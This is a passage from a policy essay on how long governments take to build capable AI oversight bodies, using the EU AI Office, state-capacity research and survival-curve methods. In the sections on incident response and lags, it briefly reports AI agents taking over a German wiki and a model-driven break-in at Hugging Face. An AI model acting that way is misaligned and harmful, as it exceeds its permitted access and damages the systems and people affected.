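The best evidence concerns construction permits. *The 'big stuck' in state capability and premature load bearing* (Pritchett, 2019) reports a comparison between how long a permit should legally take in each country and how long firms said it took. In Sudan in 2014, a permit should have taken 270 days, but 101 of 108 firms got theirs in under 15 days, probably mostly by evading the rules. Among the least capable states, those with longer legal procedures had more of these very fast permits. This is only an association, and governments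 might have written stricter rules because firms were already evading the old ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a tougher law produces tougher enforcement.

The European AI Office would face an equivalent problem if it received more safety reports than its staff had time to challenge. If they let weak reports through in the first year, companies may come to expect it, and the office could find it hard to become stricter. A transition period reduces this risk if the government uses it to hire and train people. The EU delayed the duties for high-risk AI, which gave national authorities more time, but the delay won't help a country that leaves its authority unstaffed until 2027.

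### How long a state takes to become capable

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also estimated how long whole states would need to become capable. They combined three governance indices into a scale from 0, typically Somalia's score, to 10, typically Singapore's. They set the threshold for "strong" capability at 6.5, just above Uruguay. If a country scores *C* and gains *g* points a year, the number of years it needs is

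*T* = (6.5 − *C*) / *g*.

If *g* is zero or negative, the country never gets there. Guatemala scored 3.43 in 2012, and its arrival date depends almost entirely on which pace one assumes:

| Assumed pace | Points per year | When Guatemala reaches 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trend since 1996 | −0.051 | Never |
| Its average since independence in 1839, if it began at 2.5 | 0.005 | 2584 |
| That of a country improving faster than 90 per cent of the others | 0.032 | 2108 |

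Andrews and colleagues found that only eight of the 102 developing countries they studied had strong state capability. Another 49 had weak or very weak capability, and it was declining in 36 of those. The researchers conclude that three- or five-year plans to build state capability are wishful thinking.

They stress that the dates are arithmetic, not forecasts. The results depend heavily on the index. In their 2012 paper, which used Singapore's level as the target, Haiti would need 583 years on one index and 4,080 on another. The calculation also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. One of the indices, the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, is rescaled every year, so a country that improves only as fast as everyone else appears to stand still.

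The underlying scores have problems too. In *Measurement and evolution of state capacity*, Savoia and Sen note that indices based on written rules can miss what happens in practice, while those based on experts' opinions can reflect the experts' biases. They found that the parts of one expert-based index, such as corruption and bureaucratic quality, rose and fell together. This may be because experts score a country on its general reputation, or because different kinds of capacity reinforce one another. Savoia and Sen concluded that developing countries' capacity had improved since the early 1990s, whereas Andrews and colleagues, using some of the same indices, found mostly stagnation or decline since 1996.

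The evidence that capable states take a long time to build is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how long. None of these figures should go into a lead-time estimate for an AI office, because an AI office is one organisation and usually belongs to a state that already has courts, tax revenue and trained officials.

### What carries over to rich countries

Most of this evidence comes from developing countries, and the capability trap in its full form probably doesn't describe the EU or Britain, but the distinction between form and function still applies there. The Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* reports that many countries' performance during the Covid-19 pandemic did not match their preparedness scores. Rich states can also lose capacity, and the Niskanen Center's *State Capacity* (2021) argues that this has happened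 in the United States.

National scores are a poor guide to a single office. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 while struggling to deliver basic schooling and health care. Fukuyama wanted separate measures for each agency, and pointed to early work by Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor on more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. Their published study, *State capacity, bureaucratic politicization, and corruption in the Brazilian State* (2017), used records on more than 326,000 civil servants and focused its main analysis on the 95 most important agencies.

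Taylor, in *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, lists the indicators. For capacity, the researchers used:

- the share of staff in core or expert careers
- the average length of service
- the use of staff on loan from other agencies
- the average salary

Researchers measured an agency's autonomy by the shares of its senior appointees, junior appointees and ordinary civil servants who belonged to a political party, and by how far a single party dominated the agency.

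To combine the indicators, the researchers treated each one as an imperfect reading of something they could not observe directly. In simplified form,

*y*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*ᵢ + error,

where *y*ᵢⱼ is agency *i*'s score on indicator *j*, *x*ᵢ is its hidden level of capacity and *b*ⱼ is how strongly the indicator tracks that level. The model estimates *b*ⱼ from the data, so the researchers did not have to decide for themselves how much a high salary should count against long service.

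Capacity and autonomy turned out to be distinct, as Fukuyama had expected. Low capacity, low autonomy and domination by one party were each associated with more corruption. The researchers measured corruption by counting stories about each agency in a leading newspaper over a decade, which is a rough measure because journalists may watch some agencies more closely than others. Low corruption also doesn't show that an agency does its job well.

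A later study by Bersch and Fukuyama separated autonomy into independence from politicians and discretion under the rules. It used a 2018 survey of more than 3,200 Brazilian officials, according to *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre. Officials who saw their agency as more independent also rated its work more highly, and performance ratings were highest at moderate levels of discretion. The same people judged both autonomy and performance, so some may have rated both highly because they liked working there.

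Autonomy can also disappear quickly. Several studies had found Brazil's bureaucracy strong and autonomous, yet President Jair Bolsonaro exerted control over it, as Bersch and Lotta discuss in *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*. An AI office that scores well on autonomy would therefore need to be reassessed regularly.

The Brazilian method needs little new data because it uses personnel records that governments already keep. If applied to an AI office without changes, though, it could give high scores for the wrong qualities. An official with 20 years in the civil service would raise the score for length of service more than a newly hired researcher who knows how to test a model, so the measure of expertise would have to specify which expertise the office needs.

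### What each milestone measures

The seven milestones fit Fukuyama's four approaches unevenly:

| Milestone | Procedures | Capacity | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May name who is in charge | May promise money | None | None |
| Enactment | Sets tasks and reporting lines | May authorise money or posts | None | May limit political interference on paper |
| Entry into force | Gives those rules legal effect | None | None | Gives any such limits legal effect |
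| Staffing | Can show whether hiring was on merit | Shows numbers and qualifications | None | Can show how many posts are political |
| First guidance | Can show how the body consults | Some evidence of legal or technical skill | One document | Little |
| First evaluation | Can show whether testers followed a sound method | Evidence that a team could run one test | One result | Little, if the company set the terms |
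| First enforcement | Can show whether the body respected the company's rights | Evidence that a team could build one case | One decision | Some evidence that it can act under pressure |

The first four milestones record only form or inputs. These can matter a great deal, since an office with no money or legal powers may be unable to do its job. But a government can complete all four without the office doing any of the work it exists for. First guidance, first evaluation and first enforcement do record work, but each records only one piece of it, and outside experts may have done much of that piece.

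One success is weak evidence that an institution can succeed repeatedly. Suppose an office's staff find the problem in only half of the dangerous models they test. They have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding the first time but, if the tests are independent, only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). The first case may also get the office's best people and most of its attention.

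### Four signs that an AI office works

None of these researchers studied AI governance bodies, so applying their work to one requires inference. Four indicators seem to follow from it, and an office could publish most of them without revealing companies' secrets.

The office should record how many models it has tested for the same danger and whether different staff can reproduce the results. The tests must also get harder as models improve, as the British institute's cyber tests have. The count would be easy to inflate, so outsiders should choose some of the models and occasionally include one with a known problem.

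Measuring the **time from incident to response** requires three dates: when the incident happened, when the office learned of it, and when the office did something that could change the outcome. The time between the first and second dates shows how fast the incident was detected, and detection was slow when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The time between the second and third dates shows how fast the office itself acted. Sending a quick letter with no useful request shouldn't count as a response.

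Fukuyama was mainly concerned with independence from politicians, but an AI governance institution also needs independence from the companies it oversees. Useful evidence includes how often a company decided when testers got access, what they could test or whether they could publish. Funding from companies is less of a problem if they are legally required to pay, as the firms under the EU's anti-money-laundering authority will be. A publicly funded evaluator that relies on voluntary cooperation may depend on companies more, because they can refuse it access.

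An office should report how many of its technical staff were there a year earlier, and how many have worked on at least two complete evaluations or investigations. Some turnover can be useful, since people who move between government and industry can bring back current knowledge. But if the only person who knows how to run a test leaves, the office may have to relearn how to run it, even if official records show that the office has done it before.

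## How the endpoint changes the estimate

Lead time is a subtraction:

*L* = date of the endpoint − date of the starting point.

The latest safe start is then *D* − *L*, where *D* is the date of the expected danger and *L* is the lead time. Because the arithmetic is simple, most disagreements about a lead time are about which two dates to use.

### Six lead times for one office

The table below measures the European AI Office against six endpoints. The main count starts on 24 January 2024, when the Commission adopted the decision to create the office. The last column applies that count to an assumed danger date of 1 January 2029, a round date used as an example, not a forecast.

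| Endpoint | Date | Days from the decision | Days from the AI Act's proposal (21 April 2021) | Latest safe start, counting from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | 21 February 2024 | 28 | 1,036 | 4 December 2028 |
| Working structure | 16 June 2024 | 144 | 1,152 | 10 August 2028 |
| Duties for model makers apply | 2 August 2025 | 556 | 1,564 | 25 June 2027 |
| Enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 921 | 1,929 | 25 June 2026 |
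| First formal requests | 24 August 2026 | 943 | 1,951 | 3 June 2026 |
| First fine | None by 6 December 2026 | More than 1,047 | More than 2,055 | Before 19 February 2026 |

A government that only needs its office to exist in law could wait until December 2028 to start. If the office needs enforcement powers, the latest safe start date has already passed. If a government started on 6 December 2026 and took as long as the EU, its office would gain those powers on 14 June 2029, five and a half months late.

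The starting point matters about as much as the endpoint. Moving the endpoint from legal existence to enforcement powers adds 893 days to the lead time, while moving the starting point from the Commission's decision back to the proposal of the Act adds 1,008. Counted from the proposal, the latest safe start for an office with powers was 21 September 2023. Two people can therefore both use correct dates to measure "the time it took to get the AI Office its powers" and still differ by almost three years.

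The shortest lead times are also the easiest to change. The 144 days to a working structure depended on an internal approval. According to Euronews (2024), Lucilla Sioli, who was to head the office, had said the approval would take longer than it did. A few officials could have moved the approval date by months in either direction.

The last row gives only a minimum. If the Commission opened a case in January 2027 and it took as long as the case against the social network X, the lead time to a first fine would be about five years. A government with the same lead time would have had to start in January 2024, when the EU did, to issue its first fine by the assumed danger date.

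### Bargaining, waiting and building

The wait for an institution has three parts: political bargaining over a law, the transition period that lawmakers write into it, and building time, when the institution hires people, writes procedures and learns to do its job. Only building time measures how fast a government can build an institution.

The legal stages of the AI Act are easy to date. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, 961 days after the proposal. Formal approval, publication and the short delay before entry into force took another 237 days. The transition period then lasted 731 days, until the general application date given in Article 113 (ai-act-law.eu).

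The European Commission set up the office before the Act passed, so the 921 days from its decision to the enforcement powers cover the last 190 days of the legislative process and all 731 days of the transition period. Once the Act became law, the office was due to gain those powers on 2 August 2026, regardless of how much hiring it had done.

An office can use a power only when it has both the legal right and the ability to use it:

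date of readiness = the later of (date the power applies, date the building is done).

Outsiders know when the AI Office's powers began to apply, but not when the office was fully set up, or whether it has been. According to Mätzler, the office sent information requests on 24 August 2026, which shows that it could draft and send compulsory questions within 943 days of the decision. It may have had the practical ability to do this a year earlier, when it did not yet have the legal power.

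An early start can make a government look slow in a dataset of lead times. If the Commission had waited to create the office until the Act entered into force, the time from the office's founding to the start of its powers would have been 731 days instead of 921. The office would have ranked as a faster case despite having six months less to prepare.

Which parts to count depends on the question. A government that has no law yet and wants to know when to propose one should include bargaining, transition and any building time that continues afterwards. But its legislators may not take as long as the EU's did. The European Parliament's activity report for 2019 to 2024, *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, puts the average time from proposal to signature at 20 months, while the AI Act took almost 38. Laws that went through Parliament's urgent procedure, which it used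 mainly for Brexit, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, took 1.7 months on average, but most of them were probably much simpler than the AI Act. The 2026 amendments to the Act are a closer comparison, and they took about eight months.

If legislators had dropped the transition period, the enforcement powers would have taken effect on 1 August 2024. The office was still short of staff then, so the time needed to build it would probably have been the constraint, and a lead time measured to the legal date would have been too short.

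The best evidence on how long an institution takes to build comes from bodies that didn't have to wait for a statute, such as the British and American testing institutes. Each ran its first test within about eight months of being promised access. A regulator that has to test models also needs time to learn how to turn a test result into a legal case.

Slow building can also lengthen the transition period. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules on high-risk AI partly for this reason. For uses such as hiring and lending, the rules now apply 1,218 days after they entered into force, rather than 731. A transition period is some evidence of building time if officials based it on how long the preparations should take, as the Commission did for the EU's anti-money-laundering authority. A period set at a round two years is much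 weaker evidence.

### Waits that have not ended

The AI Office's wait for a first fine is a censored observation, because we know only that it exceeds 1,047 days. Leaving such cases out when averaging lead times across several bodies makes the average too low, because the slowest bodies are the most likely to still be waiting.

Official averages for how long EU legislation takes leave out unfinished files. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) reports that completed procedures took an average of 17 months when agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second. Parliament's average of 20 months covers only the 415 laws signed during the term. Grošek (2024) explains that a file counts as "unfinished business" if the full Parliament has not taken a final decision on it by the end of a term. In June 2024, Eunews' *Eurochamber’s ‘legacy’, suspended legislative proposals*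 (2024) reported 119 pending files. The Commission had also withdrawn 43 proposals during the term.

Some of the missing waits are very long. Negotiators reached provisional deals in 2019 and 2021 on a 2016 proposal about coordinating social security between member states, but national governments rejected both. Parliament carried the proposal over to a new term in 2019 and again in 2024. After more than seven years, it was still not counted in the average. A law on women on company boards was held up in the Council for ten years and entered the statistics only once it passed.

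An average can also change because the mix of cases changes. EU laws agreed at first reading took 18 months on average in the 2014–2019 term and 17 in the next, but the later figure is 20 months if laws passed under the urgent procedure are excluded. Parliament had hardly used that procedure before 2019, so ordinary laws probably became slower even though the overall average fell. A lead-time estimate that combines advisory panels with regulators could be misleading for the same reason.

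An invented example shows how to correct for censoring. Suppose that eight countries have set up AI regulators. Four of the regulators imposed their first fine after 1, 2, 3 and 4 years. The other four have existed for 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6 years without imposing one. The first four took 2.5 years on average. That is too low an estimate for all eight, because the average would be about 3.4 years even if the other four imposed their first fines tomorrow.

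The standard correction is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1958. It uses each body for as long as anyone has observed it. At each time *tᵢ* when a body reaches the endpoint, let *nᵢ* be the number still waiting and under observation just before, and *dᵢ* the number that reach the endpoint. The estimated share still waiting after time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all *tᵢ* up to *t*.

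For the eight regulators, this gives:

| Years since founding | Still waiting and under observation just before | First fines | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The regulator that has existed for 2.5 years counts only in the first two rows, because nobody knows yet what it will have done by year three. The last column, plotted against time, forms a survival curve. It starts at 100 per cent, steps down at each first fine and stays at 40 per cent from year four to year six. The curve first falls below half at four years, so the estimated median lead time is four years, not two and a half.

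The correction matters even more for a cautious government. If it started four years before the danger, the curve gives a 40 per cent chance that it would still have no fine by then, whereas the four cases that reached a fine would, on their own, imply no such risk. A government that wanted to be 80 per cent sure could not work out its latest safe start from these data, because the curve never falls to 20 per cent. It would know only that it needs more than six years.

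The method assumes that the bodies still waiting are otherwise like those observed for longer. This is doubtful for AI regulators, because newer ones can copy older ones and may reach the endpoint sooner. An abolished body also needs different treatment from one still waiting, because it will never reach the endpoint. If the regulator observed for 3.5 years had been abolished at that point, the estimated share reaching a first fine within four years would fall from 60 to 55 per cent.

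Governments began setting up bodies to oversee advanced AI in 2023, so any of these bodies that became operational by December 2026 did so within four years of its founding. The average wait among those bodies would be below four years even if the typical body needed ten.

We can sometimes get a partial answer without an estimator. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point, so the median wait from the AI Act's entry into force must be at least 19 months. We can't calculate the average yet.

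Survival curves do not correct for how bodies are selected into the dataset. A regulator that a minister announced and then forgot may have no founding date to record. Researchers also prefer well-documented cases, such as the AI Office. Governments that publish their dates are probably better organised than those that don't, so a list of well-documented bodies is likely to understate how long bodies take to become operational, even if it includes all those that are still not operational.

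### A model that favours earlier law

In *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, Kim (2026) used the AI Act's dates to compare two ways of closing the gap between technology and law: passing the law a year earlier, or putting it into practice a year faster. In the model, passing the law earlier reduced the "social burden" of the gap by 64.2 per cent, and putting it into practice faster reduced it by 30.3 per cent. Kim concluded that legislating earlier is about twice as effective as speeding up administration.

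The clock starts with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Technology follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(*t* − 1))),

where *t* is in years. The 1.386 comes from a study that found the computing power used in training to double about every six months. The institution follows a curve of the same shape:

*I*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.394/*r*)(*t* − *m*))),

where *r* is the length of the rollout, during which the institution goes from 10 to 90 per cent coverage, and *m* is its midpoint, when coverage reaches 50 per cent. If *a* is the time to the law's entry into force, Kim sets *m* = *a* + *r*/2. For the AI Act, *a* is 1.67 years and *r* is 2 years, so the midpoint comes after 2.67 years, in August 2025. The social burden is the area between the curves for as long as technology is ahead.

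The area between two such curves is roughly the distance between their midpoints. Technology reaches its midpoint after one year, so the initial distance is 1.67 years. Cutting a year from *a* moves the institution's midpoint by a year and reduces the distance by 60 per cent, while cutting a year from *r* moves it by half a year and reduces the distance by 30 per cent. These figures are very close to the model's results, and the remaining difference comes from the exact shapes of the curves.

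So the finding that timing is twice as effective follows almost entirely from placing the midpoint halfway through the rollout. Kim says openly that the midpoint is twice as sensitive to the start as to the rollout, and treats this as support for the simulation. But it is the same assumption, worked out by a different route. Changing only the position of the midpoint gives:

| Institution's midpoint | Reduction from a law one year earlier | Reduction from a rollout one year shorter |
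|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the rollout | 64.2% | 30.3% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 49.4% | 36.0% |
| At the end of the rollout | 39.8% | 39.2% |

With the midpoint at the end of the rollout, the advantage of earlier law practically disappears.

The best position for the midpoint depends on what "coverage" means. In Kim's version, the institution has 10 per cent coverage in August 2024, when no company had a new duty under the Act. It has 50 per cent in August 2025 and 90 per cent on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. These figures are defensible if coverage means the share of legal duties that apply. If it means the ability to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, 90 per cent is far too high for the first day of enforcement powers, and a midpoint at the end of the rollout or later is more realistic.

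Kim describes the timing strategy as starting legislative discussions earlier, but the model shortens the time until the law enters into force. EU discussions about the Act had been under way for 19 months when ChatGPT came out. Entry into force a year earlier would have meant August 2023, four months before Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act's content. In practice, saving that year requires faster bargaining, which may be harder to achieve than a faster rollout, and the model does not include the cost of either.

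The technology curve is also a guess. Kim gives no evidence for placing its midpoint exactly one year after ChatGPT. The curve puts technology 98 per cent of the way to its ceiling by August 2026, although AI has kept improving quickly since. A different curve would change the percentages. Kim does warn that they illustrate structural trends and are not precise predictions.

The model does support the weaker claim that passing a law a year earlier brings every later endpoint forward by a year, provided the rollout takes just as long whenever it begins. A hurried law might lengthen the rollout by leaving officials more details to settle.

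### Measuring lags from a signal

A lead time covers only one founding, and its clock starts when a government decides to act. An alternative is to start the clock when something changes in the world and to measure how long institutions take to notice and respond. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes doing this for AI that controls robots and other machines. It divides the delay into three lags:

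| Lag | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Companies deploy the technology and it begins to change people's work | Reliable data show the deployment and its effects |
| Institutional | Someone verifies a signal of a problem | An institution makes a substantive response |
| Distributive | Wages, hours or regional employment measurably change | Support reaches the affected workers or regions |

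In the paper, an institutional lag ends only with a substantive response. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count, so announcing a new AI institute or consulting on what it should do would not end the lag.

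The time intervals need to be read together with coverage. A government could respond within a week to every deployment it knows about and still have a serious lag if companies report only a tenth of their deployments. The paper's questions therefore also include how often companies report, how old the information is when it arrives, and what share of deployments the reports cover.

In the paper's warehouse example, regulators might open a review if the operating hours of autonomous machines rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. They might also do so if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. The paper offers these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them. It also does not measure any of the three lags, so it provides a way to collect data but no estimate of how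 long governments take.

The first two lags are fairly easy to apply to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a story for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, he complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If he was right, the length of the observational lag depended on when OpenAI chose to publish, and a better-staffed office would not necessarily have shortened it.

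The length of the institutional lag depends on what counts as a formal review. If a compulsory request for information is enough, the lag lasted roughly three months, from the disclosure in July to the requests in October. If only formal proceedings count, it had lasted more than four months by 6 December and had not ended. The choice of endpoint changes the estimate here too, but by weeks or months rather than years.

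An office that handles ten incidents a year produces ten observations, some of them censored, which is enough to start drawing a survival curve for a single institution. The weak point in the definition of institutional lag is that it counts from the date a problem is "verified". An office that is slow to confirm a problem can therefore report a fast response, so it should publish the date of the first warning along with the date of confirmation.

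## What the endpoint does to arguments about AI risk

People who argue about AI risk often claim that governments are slow, but they rarely give the start and end dates needed to work out how slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The comparison gives neither date, so a government can't use it to decide when to begin.

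### Published lead times

A forecast posted on an online forum comes closer to a usable estimate. It is about a hypothetical treaty in which the United States and China would ban large training runs likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals. Inspectors would visit data centres and check activity logs on the chips. The forecaster estimates that the treaty would take about four years to negotiate once leaders in both countries are alarmed, and probably up to six more months to become binding. The first audit would come about six months after governments set up an inspection body. With preparation and help from industry, enforcement could begin in one to three months.

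The starting point matters in the forecaster's precedents too. The body that verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention began work soon after the treaty took effect in April 1997, but governments had signed it in January 1993. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban dates from 1996, the same year as the treaty, but the ban had still not entered into force in 2025.

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) has a timescale of decades in mind. He credits researchers at RAND and elsewhere with developing ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability over about fifteen years, and he wants a similar effort for AI. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses Plan A as a test case. Plan A is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under it, the United States and China would reach an agreement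 in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

| Claim | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty inspections, without preparation | Governments set up an inspection body | Inspectors audit the first facility | About 6 months |
| Treaty inspections, with preparation | The treaty takes effect | "Proper enforcement" begins | 1 to 3 months |
| Ideas for nuclear strategy | Late 1940s | Governments have concepts they can use | About 15 years |
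| Plan A | The two countries agree | The pause begins | 6 years |
| Treebeard | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The longest of these lead times is at least 60 times the shortest, but the people who gave them may agree about how fast governments work. A team can audit one data centre long before it can audit them all, and the forecaster separately allows 6 to 12 months for fully implementing oversight. Plan A's six years are probably not all building time, since the pause is meant to begin when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

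### The early-start case and the sceptical case

A later endpoint strengthens the case for starting early. In 2005 the US Congress set security standards for identity cards, with a first deadline in 2008. In May 2025, federal agencies began rejecting cards that didn't comply. The planned lead time was three years and the actual one about twenty, although repeated postponements account for much of the difference. Between 1995 and 2014, federal agencies missed more than half of the deadlines that Congress set them, over 1,400 in all. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, calls agency delay pervasive and gives examples from environmental protection, healthcare and finance. Someone who expects an AI regulator to follow this pattern has good reason to want a law well before the danger arises.

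Waiting may also lengthen the lead time. Wallsten cites a 2025 paper by Steven Callander, who models the regulation of a new industry as a race. Policymakers need time to learn enough to act, but the industry uses the same time to build political power. If Callander is right, a government that starts two years later may also spend longer bargaining. But a late starter can copy institutions that already work.

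Sceptics can point to much shorter lead times. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force took eleven days, and California, which used an existing office, had an enforcer for SB 53 in about three months. If preparation takes only weeks or months, a government can safely wait for better evidence. This argument is fair for coordinating officials or suing a company, but poor for testing a model for dangerous abilities.

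The choice of endpoint doesn't always follow this pattern. The forum forecaster takes the danger seriously but uses early endpoints, because the forecast is about whether a treaty could be ready in time. The forecaster put the chance at 40 per cent or more, and later endpoints would have lowered it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more searching sceptical argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of change will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal".

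Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of existing institutions. For example, they would ask how to make drug trials faster instead of treating their length as fixed. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone has a dangerous model. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences.

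This changes two steps of the lead-time argument. First, if organisations adopt AI slowly, some dangers will arrive later than the technology does. Second, the institution that has to be ready may be a hospital, a bank or a group of software maintainers. For these institutions, the lead time is how long reform takes. Reform also needs an endpoint, because a hospital that has adopted a plan for cyberattacks may still be unable to treat patients when its computers fail.

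The argument is strongest for harms that require many organisations to use AI, such as mass unemployment. It is weaker for harms that don't, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any customer had adopted the model mainly responsible. Slow adoption gives defenders no extra time in such cases, though resilience still matters because a well-defended target is harder to break into.

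### Matching the endpoint to the need

A simple rule would settle many of these disputes: the endpoint should be the first milestone at which the institution can do what the argument needs. Three common needs give very different results:

| Need | What the body must be able to do | Suitable endpoint | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a dangerous capability | Test new models competently and tell someone who can act | A sound evaluation, repeated on a newer model | From promised access to a first published result: under 3 months in the US, about 11 in Britain |
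| Stop a release | Find the danger in time and make the company hold the model back | Legal powers apply, and a team has completed a realistic trial case | From the founding decision to the powers: 921 days in the EU, with no public order by 6 December 2026 |
| Punish a breach | Prove the breach and defend the decision | A contested fine for a comparable breach, upheld in court | More than 1,047 days in the EU, with no fine yet |

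A government that mainly needs warnings can therefore plan for about a year, plus the time needed to repeat the test on a newer model. If it used the AI Office's 921 days, it would think its deadline was much closer than it is. A government that needs to stop releases would make the opposite mistake if it used the British institute's eleven months.

Someone must also be able to receive a warning. If one body tests models and another can restrict them, the lead time lasts until both are ready and can share confidential results.

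Applied to the treaty forecast, the rule requires a later endpoint than the first audit. Inspectors must be able to detect a secret project, and governments must be able to respond before it succeeds. Gan calls the time available the response window:

response window = time the cheating country needs to catch up − delay before the response takes effect.

In his illustrative example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause but only 5.74 months two years later, because both countries keep adding computing power. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the treaty is worth to the countries. With no delay in responding, this happens after 18.9 months. If responding took more than about five months, the treaty would fail this test on its first day. An inspectorate that responds fast enough in the first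 year may therefore be too slow in the third. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, just over half of Plan A's five-year pause.

The rule is hard to apply to deterrence, because a company may start obeying when it first believes that a fine is likely, and no public document records that date. Using a fine upheld in court as the endpoint would then overstate the lead time. The opening of a serious case may be a better endpoint, particularly if companies change their behaviour soon afterwards. For an argument that depends on actual punishment, such as one that no company is above the law, the endpoint still has to be the fine.

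### When an early start goes wrong

An institution built early may aim at the wrong danger. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Wallsten warns that premature rules in a fast-moving field can push money, infrastructure and talent onto a poor path that then reinforces itself.

His own answer is to invest in the ability to evaluate and adapt instead of in any particular regulation. Someone who can test a model for hacking skills, for instance, will probably be useful under several different laws.

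An early start also leaves more time for politicians to change their minds. A government that starts five years early has to keep the institution funded and competent throughout that time. Wallsten writes that the US AI Safety Institute was "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years. "Dismantled" is too strong, since the institute carried on testing under a new name, but its priorities had changed.

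If a danger is close, a new institution may come too late even if work on it starts today. Suppose a government is certain that a danger will arrive in one year, but a regulator with powers takes two and a half years to set up. The regulator will not help against that danger, so the government would do better to ask existing agencies to act, arrange voluntary testing or help likely victims protect themselves. Taken alone, a long lead time and a short forecast support measures that are faster than a new institution, which is the opposite of how advocates usually use them.

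Few governments can be that certain, though. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the danger will arrive after two and a half years, a regulator begun today has a 60 per cent chance of being ready in time. It could also deal with later dangers if it missed the first. A sensible government would probably start with the measures that help soonest and build the regulator as well. Some of those measures, such as hiring testers, are also the first stage of building it.

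A partly working body can also reduce risk. The British and American institutes found flaws in companies' safeguards, and the companies fixed them without a legal order. A single endpoint wrongly counts such a body as worthless until it is complete. It is better to estimate how much of the job the body can do each year. That estimate has to include the harm from false reassurance and from taking on work the body can't yet handle, which can damage the ability it already has. An evaluator that approves a dangerous model after a weak test may be worse than none, because others may relax their own precautions.

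### Giving the danger a date

The date of the danger needs as clear a definition as the lead time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent loss of human influence over the future, and severe disruption that people could recover from. A forecast of severe disruption by 2029 is much easier to defend than one of extinction by then, and the two may call for different institutions.

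The relevant date also depends on what the institution has to do. A body that warns of a dangerous ability should be ready before any company's internal model has that ability. A body that stops releases has until the company wants to release the model, which may be months later. A body that punishes breaches can start after a breach, unless the argument relies on deterrence.

Even a threshold with a written definition can have several dates. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research.

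In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the increase was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, though the catastrophic risk from them was low. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

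The date of this threshold therefore ranges from July to November, even though everyone used the same definition and much of the same evidence. A difference of about four months would matter little to a legislature but a great deal to a body that was supposed to act within 90 days of the threshold. The low risk in July also shows why a warning threshold shouldn't serve as the date of the danger itself, since the threshold is meant to come before the danger.

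### What faster AI progress does to the sum

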